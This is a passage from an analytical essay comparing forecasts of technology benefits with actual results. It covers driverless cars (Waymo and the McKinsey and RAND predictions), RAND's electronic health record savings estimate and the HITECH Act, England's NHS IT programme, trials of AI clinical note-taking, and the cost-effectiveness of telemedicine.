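Other companies also run driverless vehicles in the United States and China. They would have had to drive more than a thousand times as far as Waymo for the forecast to have been right even for the United States alone.

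Multiplying these terms gives the number of lives saved. If Waymo reduces deaths by the same percentage as injury crashes, and if the national death rate applies to the streets where it operates, it saved about one American life in 2025. Total road deaths fell by 6.7% that year, or roughly 2,600 people, and driverless cars can explain almost none of that decline.

The forecast that 5 to 20% of driving would be autonomous by 2025 was ambitious, because people keep cars for a long time. If cars last 15 years, those sold from 2018 to 2025 would make up about half of the cars on the road. To meet the forecast, 10 to 40% of them would have had to drive themselves on every trip. In 2013 the laser sensor alone on one of Google's test cars cost $70,000.

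Waymo drove about twice as far in the first half of 2026 as in the first half of 2025. If its mileage kept doubling every year, it would reach 5% of American driving in about 2036, eleven years late. That date is probably optimistic, since growth from one half-year to the next has already slowed from about 60% to 35%. Litman (2026), in *Autonomous Vehicle Implementation Predictions*, forecasts much slower adoption, based on how earlier vehicle technologies spread. Litman doesn't expect autonomous vehicles to make up half of new sales before 2045, or half of all vehicles on the road before 2060.

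In 2020, nobody could buy the car that RAND's early-release scenario describes. Waymo opened its taxi service to the public in Phoenix that year, but its cars drove only 74,000 miles there without a driver. RAND also argued that widespread use would make the cars improve faster, because they learn from the miles they drive. Waymo's cars now have far fewer crashes than human drivers after doing a tiny fraction of the country's driving, which weakens that part of the case for early release. The other part still holds, because safe cars save few lives if few people ride in them. Kalra also warned that a backlash against a single crash "could grind the industry to a halt". Something similar happened at two companies. Teoh and colleagues attribute the end of Uber's programme to the death of a pedestrian in 2018, and the end of Cruise's to the dragging of a pedestrian in 2023.

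Self-driving trucks have also fallen short of forecasts. Bertoncello and Wee thought that highway trucks would probably be the first fully autonomous vehicles on public roads, but taxis were first. McKinsey later forecast that trucks with nobody on board could be running routinely in North America within eight years. Litman now suggests that self-driving trucks may become common in the 2030s and 2040s.

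### A looser reading of McKinsey's forecast

McKinsey might object that it never meant only driverless cars. Its heading was "autonomous and near-autonomous vehicles", which it defined as those that operate with "reduced or no human intervention". That definition could be read to include cars that steer and brake for themselves while the driver watches the road.

On that reading, the share of driving done with such systems is unknown, because nobody collects the mileage. To make up 5% of American driving, they would have to cover 166 billion miles a year. That would take about 12 million average cars with the system always on, or 23 million with it on half the time. This is possible, since many new cars can now hold their lane and their distance from the car ahead on a highway.

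But there is little reason to expect the same gain per use from a system that depends on a driver, since Waymo has achieved its reduction of 70 to 90% by removing the driver. Waymo notes that automatic emergency braking, for example, prevents about half of the crashes in which a car runs into the one ahead, and that these are about a quarter of all crashes, so it prevents about 12% of crashes overall. With a reach of 5% and a gain of 12%, McKinsey's calculation gives some 5,000 lives saved a year worldwide, a sixth of its lowest estimate.

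| | McKinsey's estimate for 2025 | Driverless cars only | Supervised cars included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of driving | 5–20% | about 0.004% (US) | unknown, possibly 5% or more |
| Reduction in crashes | 70–90% | 68–82% | probably far less than 70% |
| Lives saved | 30,000–150,000 (world) | about 1 (US) | unknown, perhaps 5,000 (world) |

The forecast therefore fails on both the narrow and the broad reading. On the narrow reading, McKinsey estimated the benefit correctly but was far off on how widely the technology would spread. On the broad reading, it may have been right about the spread, but it combined that estimate with the benefit of a different kind of car.

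### Freeways and recalls

Waymo's safety figures leave out freeways, where its driverless mileage is still small. In the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied, 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happened on interstates and freeways. Quartz (2026) reports a related objection from analysts, that the cars drive only on city roads Waymo has mapped in advance. IIHS president David Harkey said that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026).

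Events in 2026 gave some support to this caution. In November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had driven into a closed construction zone and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year. By the end of the month, the company had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix (Carscoops, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

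Waymo says that nobody crashed or got hurt in the freeway incidents, and its taxis kept working on city streets. The 82% comes from those streets, so the incidents don't change it, but it shouldn't be applied to freeways. The incidents also show one way automation differs from human driving. When one driver enters a construction zone by mistake, other drivers can carry on, but a fault in shared software may be in every car at once. A regulator may then stop the whole fleet, and reach falls overnight.

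### Added traffic

Making car travel easier tends to increase it. With autonomous vehicles, people who can't drive could travel alone, commuters could accept longer journeys, and taxis would drive empty between passengers. Litman thinks total traffic could rise or fall, because autonomous taxis might also lead households to own fewer cars. Under current policies, though, Litman expects vehicle travel to grow by 10 to 30%.

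Fagnant and Kockelman allowed for some of this by assuming that each autonomous car would cover 20% more miles than an ordinary one at 10% adoption, and 10% more at 90%. Their mileage totals left out the extra trips that less congested roads would attract, but they noted that even half the usual response to new road space would increase total driving by 37% at 90% adoption.

Their simulation may also underestimate empty driving, which made up 7 to 10% of the shared autonomous cars' mileage. Nearly half of the crashed Waymos in the IIHS sample were empty. If empty and occupied cars crash equally often per mile, nearly half of Waymo's miles were empty, far more than in the simulation. However, the sample is small, and a young service probably has more empty driving than a mature one.

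Teoh and colleagues warn that added traffic could reduce or even reverse the safety benefit. Waymo answers that it would have to increase total driving by more than 80% to cause a net increase in crashes, which it considers unrealistic. That arithmetic is wrong, and the mistake understates Waymo's safety margin. Because its cars have 18% as many injury crashes per mile as human drivers, a Waymo trip that replaces a car trip would have to be more than five times as long to cause more crashes than it prevents. The net effect depends on how many Waymo trips replace a car trip at all. A passenger who would otherwise have walked or taken a train adds a little risk and removes almost none. Injury crashes fall as long as more than 18 of every 100 Waymo miles, including those driven empty, replace a mile that somebody would have driven, which is very likely the case.

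So far, driverless taxis have probably made congestion slightly worse where they operate, if they have had any effect at all. They add traffic from the first car, because an empty taxi takes up as much road as a full one. The smoother flow that Fagnant and Kockelman expected requires roughly one car in ten to be autonomous, and they warned that the effect would be much weaker at one in 200. Across the country, the actual share is closer to one mile in every 19,000 driven.

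### Time, fuel, parking and access

At this scale the other predicted savings are too small to find in national statistics. Waymo's mileage in the year to June 2026 equals that of about 12,000 average cars. Even if each car produced the full $2,110 that Fagnant and Kockelman estimated, the total would be $26 million a year, compared with their estimate of $25.3 billion for 10% adoption.

The gain per use is also doubtful, because it depends heavily on what the service replaces. Bertoncello and Wee's estimate of 50 minutes saved a day applies to people who would otherwise drive. People who switch from human-driven taxis gain no time, because they could already read or work on the way. Waymo's electric cars burn no petrol, but neither do electric cars with human drivers. Parking is more promising, since a taxi doesn't need a space at each passenger's destination. But Fagnant and Kockelman assumed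 the saving of $250 a year per car, and cities will save land only if enough people give up their own cars.

One hoped-for benefit of driverless cars was that disabled and older people could travel without depending on anyone else. Fagnant and Kockelman described this benefit but put no figure on it. In a few cities, people who can't drive can now ride alone in a driverless car. Litman had expected affluent non-drivers to be able to do this in the 2030s. But they could already take a taxi, and its driver could help them to the door or lift a wheelchair into the boot. Litman lists the lack of such help as a drawback of driverless taxis. For many of these passengers, the gain will therefore depend on price. Litman expects driverless taxis to cost less than human-driven ones but more than public transport, and doesn't expect them to give people on low incomes much independence until the 2040s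 at the earliest.

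## Whether organisations change how they work, and the case of electronic health records

A driverless taxi delivers its safety gain on every trip, whatever the passenger does, but an electronic health record delivers much less by itself. It replaces a patient's paper chart with a computer file and often comes with order entry, software that lets doctors prescribe drugs and request tests and warns them about allergies or dangerous combinations. A hospital saves money only if it then changes how it works, for example by discharging patients sooner or employing fewer people to fetch and file charts.

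In 2005 RAND estimated that electronic health record systems could save the United States more than $81 billion a year. Nearly all American hospitals have since bought them, but nobody has shown savings close to that amount.

### How RAND reached $81 billion

In *Can Electronic Medical Record Systems Transform Health Care?*, Hillestad, Bigelow and colleagues estimated efficiency savings of $77.4 billion a year once 90% of hospitals and doctors had electronic health records, which they assumed would take 15 years from 2004. They also expected electronic order entry to prevent 200,000 harmful drug reactions a year in hospitals and two million elsewhere, adding about $4.5 billion to the savings.

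Bigelow, Fonkych and Girosi (2005), in *Technical Executive Summary*, give the formula for each efficiency saving:

saving in year t = s × B × N × (pₜ − p₂₀₀₄)

B is what one hospital or doctor spends on a task each year, s is the fraction of that spending the records save, N is the number of hospitals or doctors, and p is the share of them that have adopted the records. In their example, a doctor spends $7,000 a year on typists for dictated notes, and the records save half of it. If 100,000 more doctors adopt the records, the country saves $350 million a year.

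RAND took B and N from national accounts and professional associations. Values for s were much harder to find, and RAND took them from reports about particular hospitals and practices.

| Source of saving | Yearly saving at 90% adoption | Reductions in the reports RAND used |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter hospital stays | $34.7 billion | 5.1%, 10.5%, 30% |
| Nurses' unproductive time | $13.7 billion | 10%, 10.8%, 16% |
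| Drugs for outpatients | $11.8 billion | 5%, 10%, 15% |
| Seven smaller items | $17.2 billion | 11% to 100% |

The estimate relies on three reports about length of stay for 45% of its total saving. A randomised trial at a public hospital found that stays fell by 10.5%, and a magazine article about one teaching hospital reported a fall of 30%. The average across the three reports is 15%. Without the magazine article, the average is 8% and the estimated saving from shorter stays falls by about half, to $18 billion.

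Even if the figure for length of stay is correct, shorter stays might not save money. Hagen and Richmond (2008), in *Evidence on the Costs and Benefits of Health Information Technology*, reviewed the estimate for the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which advises Congress on the cost of proposed laws. They pointed out that if a hospital shortens stays by doing the same procedures sooner, some of the cost moves to an earlier day. If it shortens them by sending patients to a nursing facility, the facility's costs go up.

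They had similar doubts about the savings from replacing paper charts. About half of doctors worked in practices with fewer than four practitioners, where the person who fetched the charts also booked appointments and sent out bills. Electronic records might save that person an hour a day, but the practice would still need someone to do the other work.

Some of the other evidence came from companies that sold the systems. Of RAND's eleven figures for the saving on typing, five came from vendors' websites or from an analysis written for a vendor, and they average 96%. The other six average 55%, and the only one from a peer-reviewed scientific journal is 29%. Typing made up just $1.7 billion of the total, so this had little effect on the headline figure. The outpatient drug saving matters more, and two of its three sources were consultants' analyses that no journal had reviewed.

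### Leaving out the failures

RAND called its figures potential savings and wrote that they were "not predictions of what will happen". It assumed that hospitals and doctors would adopt connected systems widely, use them effectively and make "appropriate changes in health care". The total is therefore an estimate of potential benefit, in the same sense as McKinsey's estimate for surgical robots.

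RAND's other important choice was to take its values of s from the successes. When a study found that the records had no effect or made things worse, RAND attributed this to poor or unfinished implementation.

Suppose ten hospitals install the same system. Costs fall by 15% at four of them, stay the same at four, and rise by 5% at two. The average saving is 5%. An analyst who excludes the last six as badly run gets 15%. For hospitals that spend $500 billion a year in total, the analyst would estimate annual savings of $75 billion instead of $25 billion.

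The method can even show a saving where there is none. If a system has no effect on costs, but costs fall by 6% in half the hospitals and rise by 6% in the other half for unrelated reasons, the average saving is zero across all the hospitals but 6% across the successes. Collecting more studies doesn't correct the error, because the analyst discards the new failures too.

RAND did report uncertainty, by running its model many times with different values of s, but it drew those values from the spread among favourable reports. The simulation could therefore show that savings might be smaller than the average in those reports, but not that the average hospital might save nothing.

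Bigelow and colleagues defended the choice by saying it would be "unduly pessimistic to assume that failures are forever". After CBO's criticism, RAND's *Some Concerns About the CBO Study on Evidence of HIT Costs* added that the study had left out only "a few cases of negative effects", mostly errors, and that systems with such problems would not spread. It also argued that the total was conservative because it omitted several benefits, such as easier billing and better research data.

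The defence works for a hospital manager who wants to know what a well-run project can achieve. But a national total also depends on the share of hospitals that will succeed, and RAND in effect assumed that every adopter would. The reply also does not address the studies that found no effect, of which Hagen and Richmond cited peer-reviewed examples. The 2005 paper had treated such studies in the same way as the negative ones. And if an analyst blames every disappointing result on implementation, no result can lower the estimate.

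### From a potential to a law

Cerner, General Electric, Hewlett-Packard, Johnson & Johnson and Xerox paid for the study. Cerner and General Electric sold electronic record systems. CBO said it objected only to the analysis and how people were using it, not to the funding.

*Can Information Technology Transform Health Care?* (2005), a set of briefing slides by Hillestad, one of the estimate's authors, put the $77 billion and "Government should act now" on the same page. A news item from the same week, the Commonwealth Fund's *Wide Use of Health Infotech Could Save $162 Billion a Year* (2005), dropped the qualifications and said that connected systems "would" save $162 billion. That is double the $81 billion because it adds savings from preventing and managing chronic disease. For those savings, RAND had assumed that half of chronically ill patients would join management programmes and that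 the country would get 20% of the possible benefit from healthier living, although patients follow lifestyle advice only about 10% of the time.

In June 2008 Barack Obama, then running for president, promised to lower health premiums by up to $2,500 per family within one term, partly through electronic records. Henig and Robertson (2008) found in *Obama's Inflated Health 'Savings'* that the campaign had counted RAND's full $77 billion, which RAND's model did not reach until 2019. Hillestad told them he was "not real confident" that adoption would reach 90% even by 2019.

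The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) had published its criticism a month earlier. It objected to RAND's baseline, as well as to the assumption of effective use and the omission of failures. RAND compared each future year with adoption in 2004, as if adoption would not have grown without new policies. RAND replied that its model was not static, since adoption grew along a 15-year curve. CBO's *The RAND health IT study redux* (2008) pointed out that only the forecast followed this curve, while the baseline stayed at the 2004 level.

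The size of this error depends on how many hospitals and doctors would have adopted electronic records anyway. CBO later expected 45% of hospitals and 65% of doctors to do so by 2019 without any new law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act*. If a law raised both to 90%, and everything else in RAND's model were right, the law would account for about $45 billion of the $77 billion a year.

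Congress passed the HITECH Act in February 2009. The act offered hospitals and doctors extra payments for using electronic records, and later cut payments to those who did not. *Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health Act* (2009), a summary by staff of the House Committees on Energy and Commerce, Ways and Means, and Science and Technology, opened with the flat statement that the technology "helps save lives and lower costs". McKnight's Long-Term Care News (2013) reported a belief that RAND's study helped push Congress to act. This is plausible, but nobody can say how many votes the study changed.

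The official forecast for the law, which Congress had in front of it, was far more modest than RAND's. CBO expected the Act to add $32.7 billion to spending by Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes, through 2019 and to save them about $12.5 billion. It expected costs across the whole health system to fall by about 0.3%. *The Potential Benefits and Costs of Increased Adoption of Health Information Technology* (Hillestad 2008), testimony to the Senate, put the potential saving at 4%. The two percentages measure different things, because CBO counted only the law's additional effect.

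### Adoption without the savings

By the time RAND reviewed its forecast, about 40% of doctors and 27% of hospitals had at least a basic electronic health record system. Kellermann and Jones (2013), in *What It Will Take to Achieve the As-Yet-Unfulfilled Promises*, found mixed evidence on whether the records worked, and judged care to be only marginally better or more efficient, "if that". They also noted a rise in American health spending from $2 trillion in 2005 to $2.8 trillion. The rise is weak evidence against the forecast, because RAND's model projected savings of $21 billion in its fifth year and $59 billion in its tenth, which an $800 billion increase could easily hide.

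Kellermann and Jones gave three reasons for the disappointment:

- Hospitals and doctors had been slow to adopt the records.
- The systems did not exchange data. Kellermann and Jones compared them to frequent-flyer cards, which tie a customer to one airline, when patients needed something more like a bank card that works in any machine.
- Hospitals had not reorganised their work, and most insurers still paid for each service separately.

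They concluded that the 2005 analysis was not at fault, and that the benefits "should be realized" once its conditions were met. But McKnight's reported them as saying the predictions had been too optimistic.

The rival explanation is that the predicted savings were never possible. In a follow-up to a New York Times report on electronic health records, Lohr (2012) quoted a critic who called the savings "vaporware", the industry's word for software that a company announces but never delivers. The National Academy of Medicine's *Information Technology Interoperability and Use for Better Care and Evidence* gives a more careful assessment, stating that many detailed studies show value from particular functions, such as prompts and guidelines, but that none had shown a favourable total effect across the industry.

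Slow adoption is now the weakest of the three reasons. By 2021 the federal office for health IT counted certified systems in 96% of hospitals and 78% of doctors' offices, close to the 90% that RAND had assumed. The other two reasons describe real problems, but they don't excuse the original estimate, because RAND knew about both in 2005 and still published a total that assumed they would be solved. It warned that the market might fail to connect the systems. It also wrote that doctors and hospitals would pay for the records while insurers kept most of the savings, and that better care for chronic illness would reduce hospitals' income.

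Hagen and Richmond's example of a duplicated test shows how strong that incentive is. A doctor who can see last week's scan in the record can avoid ordering another. But the doctor gains nothing by skipping the scan if an outside laboratory does it, and loses the fee if the doctor owns the scanner. Kaiser Permanente's health plan and hospitals have the same owners, so it saves money when a patient avoids a visit. Its doctors used the records to replace some unnecessary appointments with phone calls and emails.

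### Costs, bills and doctors' time

Most studies of how hospitals and doctors used electronic records have not found lower costs. *The Effects of Health Information Technology on the Costs and Quality of Medical Care* (Agha, 2014) followed Medicare patients at hospitals that adopted the systems between 1998 and 2005. Billed charges rose by about 1.3% at first, and there were no savings even five years after adoption. Deaths and readmissions barely changed. These were early systems, and later ones may have done better.

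Electronic records may even have increased some of the costs they were expected to reduce. *Digital Records May Not Cut Health Costs, Study Cautions* (Lohr, 2012) reported on research which concluded that computerised records might encourage doctors to order expensive tests more often. The study compared doctors with and without the systems but did not assign them at random, so doctors who order many scans may have been more eager to buy the systems. Still, the study does not support RAND's assumption that the records would cut outpatient scans by 14%.

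The records also made billing easier. Conversable Economist's *Why Has Health Information Technology Been Ineffective?* (2013) quotes a New York Times analysis that found hospitals received $1 billion more from Medicare in 2010 than five years earlier, at least partly because they had changed the billing codes for emergency patients. Some of this may be fair payment for work that hospitals had previously not recorded. Either way, the insurer paid more, although RAND had expected insurers to benefit most.

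Sinsky and colleagues (2016) observed 57 American doctors and found that they spent 49% of the working day on electronic records and desk work, and 27% face to face with patients. Nobody had timed the same doctors with paper charts, so the study can't show how much of this the computers caused. But RAND had allowed for a loss of only 15% of a doctor's productivity for only three months.

Overall, the evidence is limited for the amount of money involved. RAND's *Researchers Propose Changes to Improve Research About Health Information Technology* (2015) criticises too many studies for measuring value incompletely and giving too little detail about how hospitals introduced their systems. Such research could have missed savings of a few billion dollars, but it would be much less likely to miss savings of $77 billion a year.

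### England's National Programme for IT

England is a useful comparison because its National Health Service pays for most care and runs most hospitals, so the buyer of a records system also keeps the savings. In 2002 the government began buying systems centrally, aiming to give every patient an electronic record by 2010.

The National Audit Office, which examines government spending for Parliament, concluded in 2011 that the £2.7 billion spent by then on detailed care records was not value for money. In 2013 it reviewed the health department's final statement of benefits for the whole programme. By March 2012 the programme had cost £7.3 billion and produced an estimated £3.7 billion of benefits, or about 50p for each pound spent.

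The department still forecast that benefits would reach £10.7 billion over the life of the systems, against a total cost of £9.8 billion. The programme would therefore pay for itself only if it produced at least another £6.1 billion of benefits after 2012. The Audit Office considered the forecast very uncertain.

This counts against the idea that American payment rules explain the whole shortfall, but it is an imperfect test because many English hospitals never received the systems the government had ordered. The programme failed partly at delivery, before anyone could find out whether staff would change how they worked.

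### AI note-taking

Some hospitals now use AI to reduce the time doctors spend on electronic health records. The software drafts a note from the audio of the consultation, and the doctor checks and signs it.

Lukac and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, to one of two such products or to neither for two months. Compared with the control group, time spent on notes fell by 9.5% among doctors given Nabla and by 1.7% among those given Microsoft's DAX Copilot, though the smaller fall could easily be chance. Doctors used the software in only about 30% of visits. If all of Nabla's effect came from those visits, it cut the time for each of those notes by nearly a third, although doctors probably chose the visits that best suited the software.

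Afshar and colleagues (2025) found a larger effect in a randomised trial of another product, Abridge, with 66 clinicians at the University of Wisconsin. Clinicians using it spent about 30 minutes less a day on documentation and reported less exhaustion.

Saving half an hour a day helps a tired doctor, but whether it saves anyone money depends on how the doctor uses the time. If the doctor goes home earlier, the clinic spends as much on the doctor as before, plus the price of the software. If the doctor sees an extra patient, the clinic earns another fee, which pays for the software but adds to the insurer's bill.

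## Whether a new service replaces the old one, and the case of telemedicine

Telemedicine, or medical care at a distance, can add to an insurer's bill just as AI note-taking can. The patient may talk to a doctor by phone or video, or take readings at home and send them to a nurse. Forecasts of savings nearly always assume that the remote contact replaces something more expensive, such as an office visit or a hospital stay. But someone who would have waited for a sore throat to clear up may now call a doctor. That call is added use, meaning use of a new service that does not replace use of the old one.

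### The break-even share

If s is the share of remote contacts that replace a visit, then

saving per remote contact = s × cost of a visit − cost of a remote contact

Telemedicine therefore saves money only if s is larger than the cost of a remote contact divided by the cost of a visit.

KFF Health News' *Are Virtual Doctor Visits Really Cost-Effective?* cites a RAND study of a Californian health plan, in which the average cost was about $79 for a telehealth visit and $146 for an office visit. At those costs, telehealth saves the plan money only if more than 54% of telehealth visits (79/146) replace an office visit. The plan saves $67 per telehealth visit if all of them do and $38 if 80% do, but loses $35 if only 30% do.

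The formula leaves out anything that happens after the call. If the patient still needs to come in, the total cost includes both the call and the visit. A call that leads to early diagnosis of a serious illness, on the other hand, may save far more than the cost of one visit.

### Monitoring patients at home

Forecasters expected the largest savings for people with long-term illnesses to come from avoided hospital stays. *Vital Signs via Broadband* (Litan, 2008) estimated that remote monitoring could save the United States a net $197 billion over 25 years. AT&T, which sells broadband, supported the study. More than 90% of the estimated saving came from three conditions: heart failure, diabetes and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), which makes it hard to breathe.

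England's health department tested monitoring on the same three conditions in a large randomised trial, the Whole System Demonstrator. *Effect of telehealth on use of secondary care and mortality* (Steventon, Bardsley and colleagues, 2012) describes the trial, which recruited 3,230 patients from 179 general practices in Cornwall, Kent and the London borough of Newham. Researchers randomly assigned each practice to offer telehealth or only the usual care. Telehealth patients weighed themselves or measured their blood sugar or blood oxygen up to five days a week, and the equipment sent the readings to nurses, who followed up worrying ones. A separate part of the trial tested home sensors and alarms.

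The Department of Health published its headline results in December 2011, before any of the research papers appeared. *Whole System Demonstrator Programme* (2011) reported that telehealth could, "if used correctly", cut deaths by 45%, emergency admissions by 20% and hospital costs by 8%. The same document announced a campaign called Three Million Lives, named after the number of people the department thought could benefit from telehealth or from home sensors and alarms. It said this was "not a national target".

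Three months later the care services minister, Paul Burstow, told a conference that the technology "could save the NHS up to £1.2 billion over five years", as Pharmafile's *Government touts telehealth scheme* (2012) reported. He also committed the government to reaching three million patients. England then had about 5,000 telehealth users.

The projected saving of £1.2 billion over five years, spread over three million people, is £80 per person a year. The trial's equipment and monitoring cost £1,847 per patient a year, so at that price, spending on each patient's other care would have had to fall by more than £1,900 a year to save that much. Burstow expected prices to fall, and home sensors may cost less than telehealth, so the required reduction was probably smaller. He acknowledged "substantial initial costs".

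### The trial's results on deaths and hospital costs

The headline percentages accurately described the difference between the two groups. Over 12 months, 4.6% of telehealth patients died, compared with 8.3% of the others. Emergency admissions averaged 0.54 per person in the telehealth group and 0.68 in the other. But in their paper in the medical journal BMJ, Steventon and colleagues were much more cautious about what had caused the difference and about the effect on costs.

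Hospital care cost £188 less per telehealth patient over the year, not counting the cost of telehealth itself. The difference was not statistically significant. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the confidence interval ran from a saving of £629 to an extra cost of £228. Telehealth patients had used less hospital care even in the 90 days before the trial, £427 worth compared with £506 for the comparison group. That earlier gap is equivalent to about £320 a year, which is more than the later saving.

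In the first three months of the trial, emergency admissions among patients without telehealth rose from 0.13 to 0.18 per person. Without those three months, the difference between the groups in the share of patients admitted to hospital would not have been significant. Steventon and colleagues suggest that staff may have found untreated problems when they visited patients to enrol them, or that patients became anxious when they learned they would have to wait a year for the equipment. In either case, the trial itself would have caused part of the difference, and a national programme would not reproduce that part.

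The difference in deaths, about 60 people, is harder to dismiss, because chance alone would very rarely produce a gap that large. But recruiters often knew which group a practice was in when they enrolled its patients, so they may have unintentionally enrolled slightly healthier people for telehealth. Adjusting for a score that predicts emergency admissions did not remove the difference, but the researchers couldn't get a fuller adjustment to work. Nobody has established how the equipment would have saved so many people.

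### Cost per year of healthy life

For *Cost effectiveness of telehealth for patients with long term conditions*, Henderson, Knapp and colleagues asked 965 of the patients about their health and the services they had used. They measured the benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each equal to one year of life in full health. Telehealth patients gained 0.012 QALYs more than the others, or about four days of full health. Each additional QALY cost £92,000. The body that advises the National Health Service on which treatments to buy usually accepts £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY.

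Telehealth seemed to replace some other care. In the last three months of the trial, telehealth patients used an average of £1,139 worth of other health and social care, compared with £1,380 for patients without telehealth. But telehealth itself cost £457 per patient over the same three months, almost twice the £241 difference.

Telehealth did not replace contacts with general practitioners. Bardsley, Steventon and Doll (2013), in *Impact of telehealth on general practice contacts*, found that telehealth patients had 8.99 contacts with a general practitioner during the year and patients without telehealth had 8.85, a difference well within chance. Contacts with practice nurses did not change significantly either.

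The figure of £92,000 leaves out the difference in deaths, so it isn't enough to judge whether telehealth was good value. The extra cost was about £1,100 per patient a year. If telehealth kept 3.7 more people alive for every 100 who used it, and each of them gained one QALY, the average gain would be 0.049 QALYs. The cost per QALY would then be about £22,500 before counting the survivors' later care, which is acceptable by the usual standard. Telehealth's value therefore depends heavily on the difference in deaths, which nobody has explained.

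Henderson and colleagues also calculated that if equipment prices fell by 80% and the monitoring centres worked at full capacity, the cost of telehealth would fall to £12,000 per QALY. That would make it worth buying, but telehealth patients would still cost £109 more a year than patients without it. Telehealth would therefore not pay for itself, which the £1.2 billion projection required it to do.

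### The end of Three Million Lives

The government had some of this evidence early. At the conference where Burstow spoke, Henderson presented a preliminary cost of £88,000 per QALY. An editorial published with the BMJ paper in June 2012 argued that the evidence did not justify a full roll-out, according to Digital Health's *No evidence for 3millionlives roll-out* (2012).

The government went ahead with telehealth in November 2012, when the new health secretary, Jeremy Hunt, promised that seven "pathfinder" areas would sign contracts to bring it to 100,000 people in the following year. The Department of Health and Social Care's announcement, *Health technologies to improve the lives of people with long-term conditions*, repeated the 45% and 20% figures and quoted Hunt as saying that technology could "save the NHS money".

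Pulse (2013), a magazine for general practitioners, asked the pathfinders how many patients they had signed up. Five gave figures, totalling just over 8,000. About 6,000 of those were in Worcestershire, which also counted people with home sensors and alarms, and 21 were in Bassetlaw. By September 2013 another magazine could find only 2,368 active telehealth users, according to *NHS England Scraps Plans To See 100k Telehealth Patients in 2013* (Pennic, 2013). That is 2.4% of the number Hunt had promised. NHS England, which by then ran the campaign, dropped the pledge in November and described it as "an ambition rather than a target".

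Part of the failure came from a reorganisation of the health service, which had moved key staff to other jobs. But local doctors also doubted the evidence, and one told Pulse that many clinicians saw telehealth as "a solution looking for a problem". Worcestershire gave up trying to buy a system because no supplier would "share risk", according to Digital Health's *3ML pathfinder programme under review* (2013). Perhaps the suppliers were not confident enough of the savings to let their income depend on them.

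In 2014 NHS England replaced the campaign with a programme to help local health services choose and buy technology, described in *Sir Bruce calls for support for technology enabled care services programme* (NHS England, 2014). Nobody has measured what the campaign saved, but with so few users it can't have been close to £1.2 billion.

The English result applies to the equipment of 2008 and to a broad group of patients. *The impact of telehealth on use of hospital care and mortality* (Steventon and Bardsley, 2012) notes that around half of the telehealth patients had a low or moderate risk of an emergency admission. Monitoring can't prevent admissions that would not have happened anyway. A service that chose only high-risk patients and monitored them through their own smartphones might well do better.

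### Video visits in the United States

American companies were meanwhile selling a simpler service, a phone or video call with a doctor about a minor illness. In 2014 the consulting firm Towers Watson estimated that this could save US employers more than $6 billion a year. Towers Watson's *Current Telemedicine Technology Could Mean Big Savings* called the figure a "maximum potential savings" because the estimate assumed that every employee and dependent would use telemedicine instead of face-to-face visits where suitable. At the time, sellers generally said that fewer than 10% of members used the service.

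*Assessment of the Feasibility and Cost of Replacing In-Person Care* (Yamamoto, 2014) gives a per-call figure that is easier to test. Telehealth companies had asked their patients where they would have gone otherwise, and Yamamoto multiplied the answers by the average cost of care at each place for privately insured patients.

| Where the patient would have gone | Share | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency room | 5.6% | $1,595 |
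| Urgent care centre | 45.8% | $116 |
| Doctor's office | 30.9% | $98 |
| Other clinic | 5.4% | $57 |
| Nowhere | 12.3% | $0 |

Based on what patients said they would have done without the call, their care would have cost an average of $176. A call cost about $50, so the saving was $126. Half of the $176 comes from the few patients who said they would have gone to an emergency room.

The $126 saving also leaves out the cost of follow-up care. The companies reported that 17% of calls did not resolve the problem, and Yamamoto put the average cost of follow-up care for those calls at $228. This adds an average of $39 to every call and reduces the saving to $87, although some office visits also lead to further care.

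Yamamoto did consider that telehealth might add to the use of care, and forecast that it would lose money for Medicare, which covers older Americans, only if at least 32.8% of callers would otherwise have done nothing. Yamamoto judged this extremely unlikely because the figure was 5.5 standard deviations above the average in the companies' surveys. But those standard deviations measured only how much the surveys differed from one another. They don't account for an error shared by all the surveys, which would occur if patients everywhere overstated how readily they would have gone to a doctor.

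That may be what happened. In *Direct-To-Consumer Telehealth May Increase Access To Care But Does Not Decrease Spending* (2017), Ashwood, Mehrotra and colleagues used the insurance claims of more than 300,000 people from 2011 to 2013 to study care for acute respiratory illnesses, such as colds and sinus infections. They estimated that 12% of telehealth visits replaced a visit to another provider and 88% were new use, almost exactly the reverse of the proportions in Yamamoto's surveys. Spending on these illnesses rose by $45 a year for each telehealth user.

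Patients chose whether to use telehealth, so the users in the claims data may have been ill more often that year. The claims study also covers only respiratory illness, which often clears up without a doctor, while the surveys covered all kinds of calls. Still, records of what people did are better evidence than their answers about what they would have done. RAND's researchers had earlier found a similar pattern at walk-in clinics in shops, where 58% of visits for minor illnesses were new use, according to Health Data Management's *Direct-to-consumer telehealth boosts spending through more utilization*. One would expect a higher share of new use for telehealth, because a phone call is more convenient than a trip to a shop.

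Services that replace more expensive care have had better results. In *How telemedicine helped this health system's patients avoid the ED*, Robeznieks reports net savings of $19 to $121 per visit at a service staffed by emergency doctors. At Penn Medicine, a hospital group in Philadelphia, a free telemedicine service for employees cost $380 per visit, while in-person care for the same conditions cost $493. The American Hospital Association's *Penn Medicine Study Crunches Big Numbers to Document Telemedicine Savings* also reports a 10% rise in demand. If all of that rise was care that patients would not otherwise have sought, about 91% of the calls still replaced an in-person visit.

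| | Remote contact | Visit | Break-even share | Share that replaced a visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yamamoto | $50 | $201 | 25% | 88% (patients' answers) |
| Yamamoto, with follow-up care | $89 | $201 | 44% | 88% (patients' answers) |
| Ashwood and colleagues | $79 | $146 | 54% | 12% (insurance claims) |
| Penn Medicine | $380 | $493 | 77% | about 91% |

The $201 is Yamamoto's average excluding patients who would not have sought care elsewhere. Yamamoto's break-even share is low enough that the forecast could have held despite a large error in the surveys, but 12% is below that share.

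### Telehealth after the pandemic

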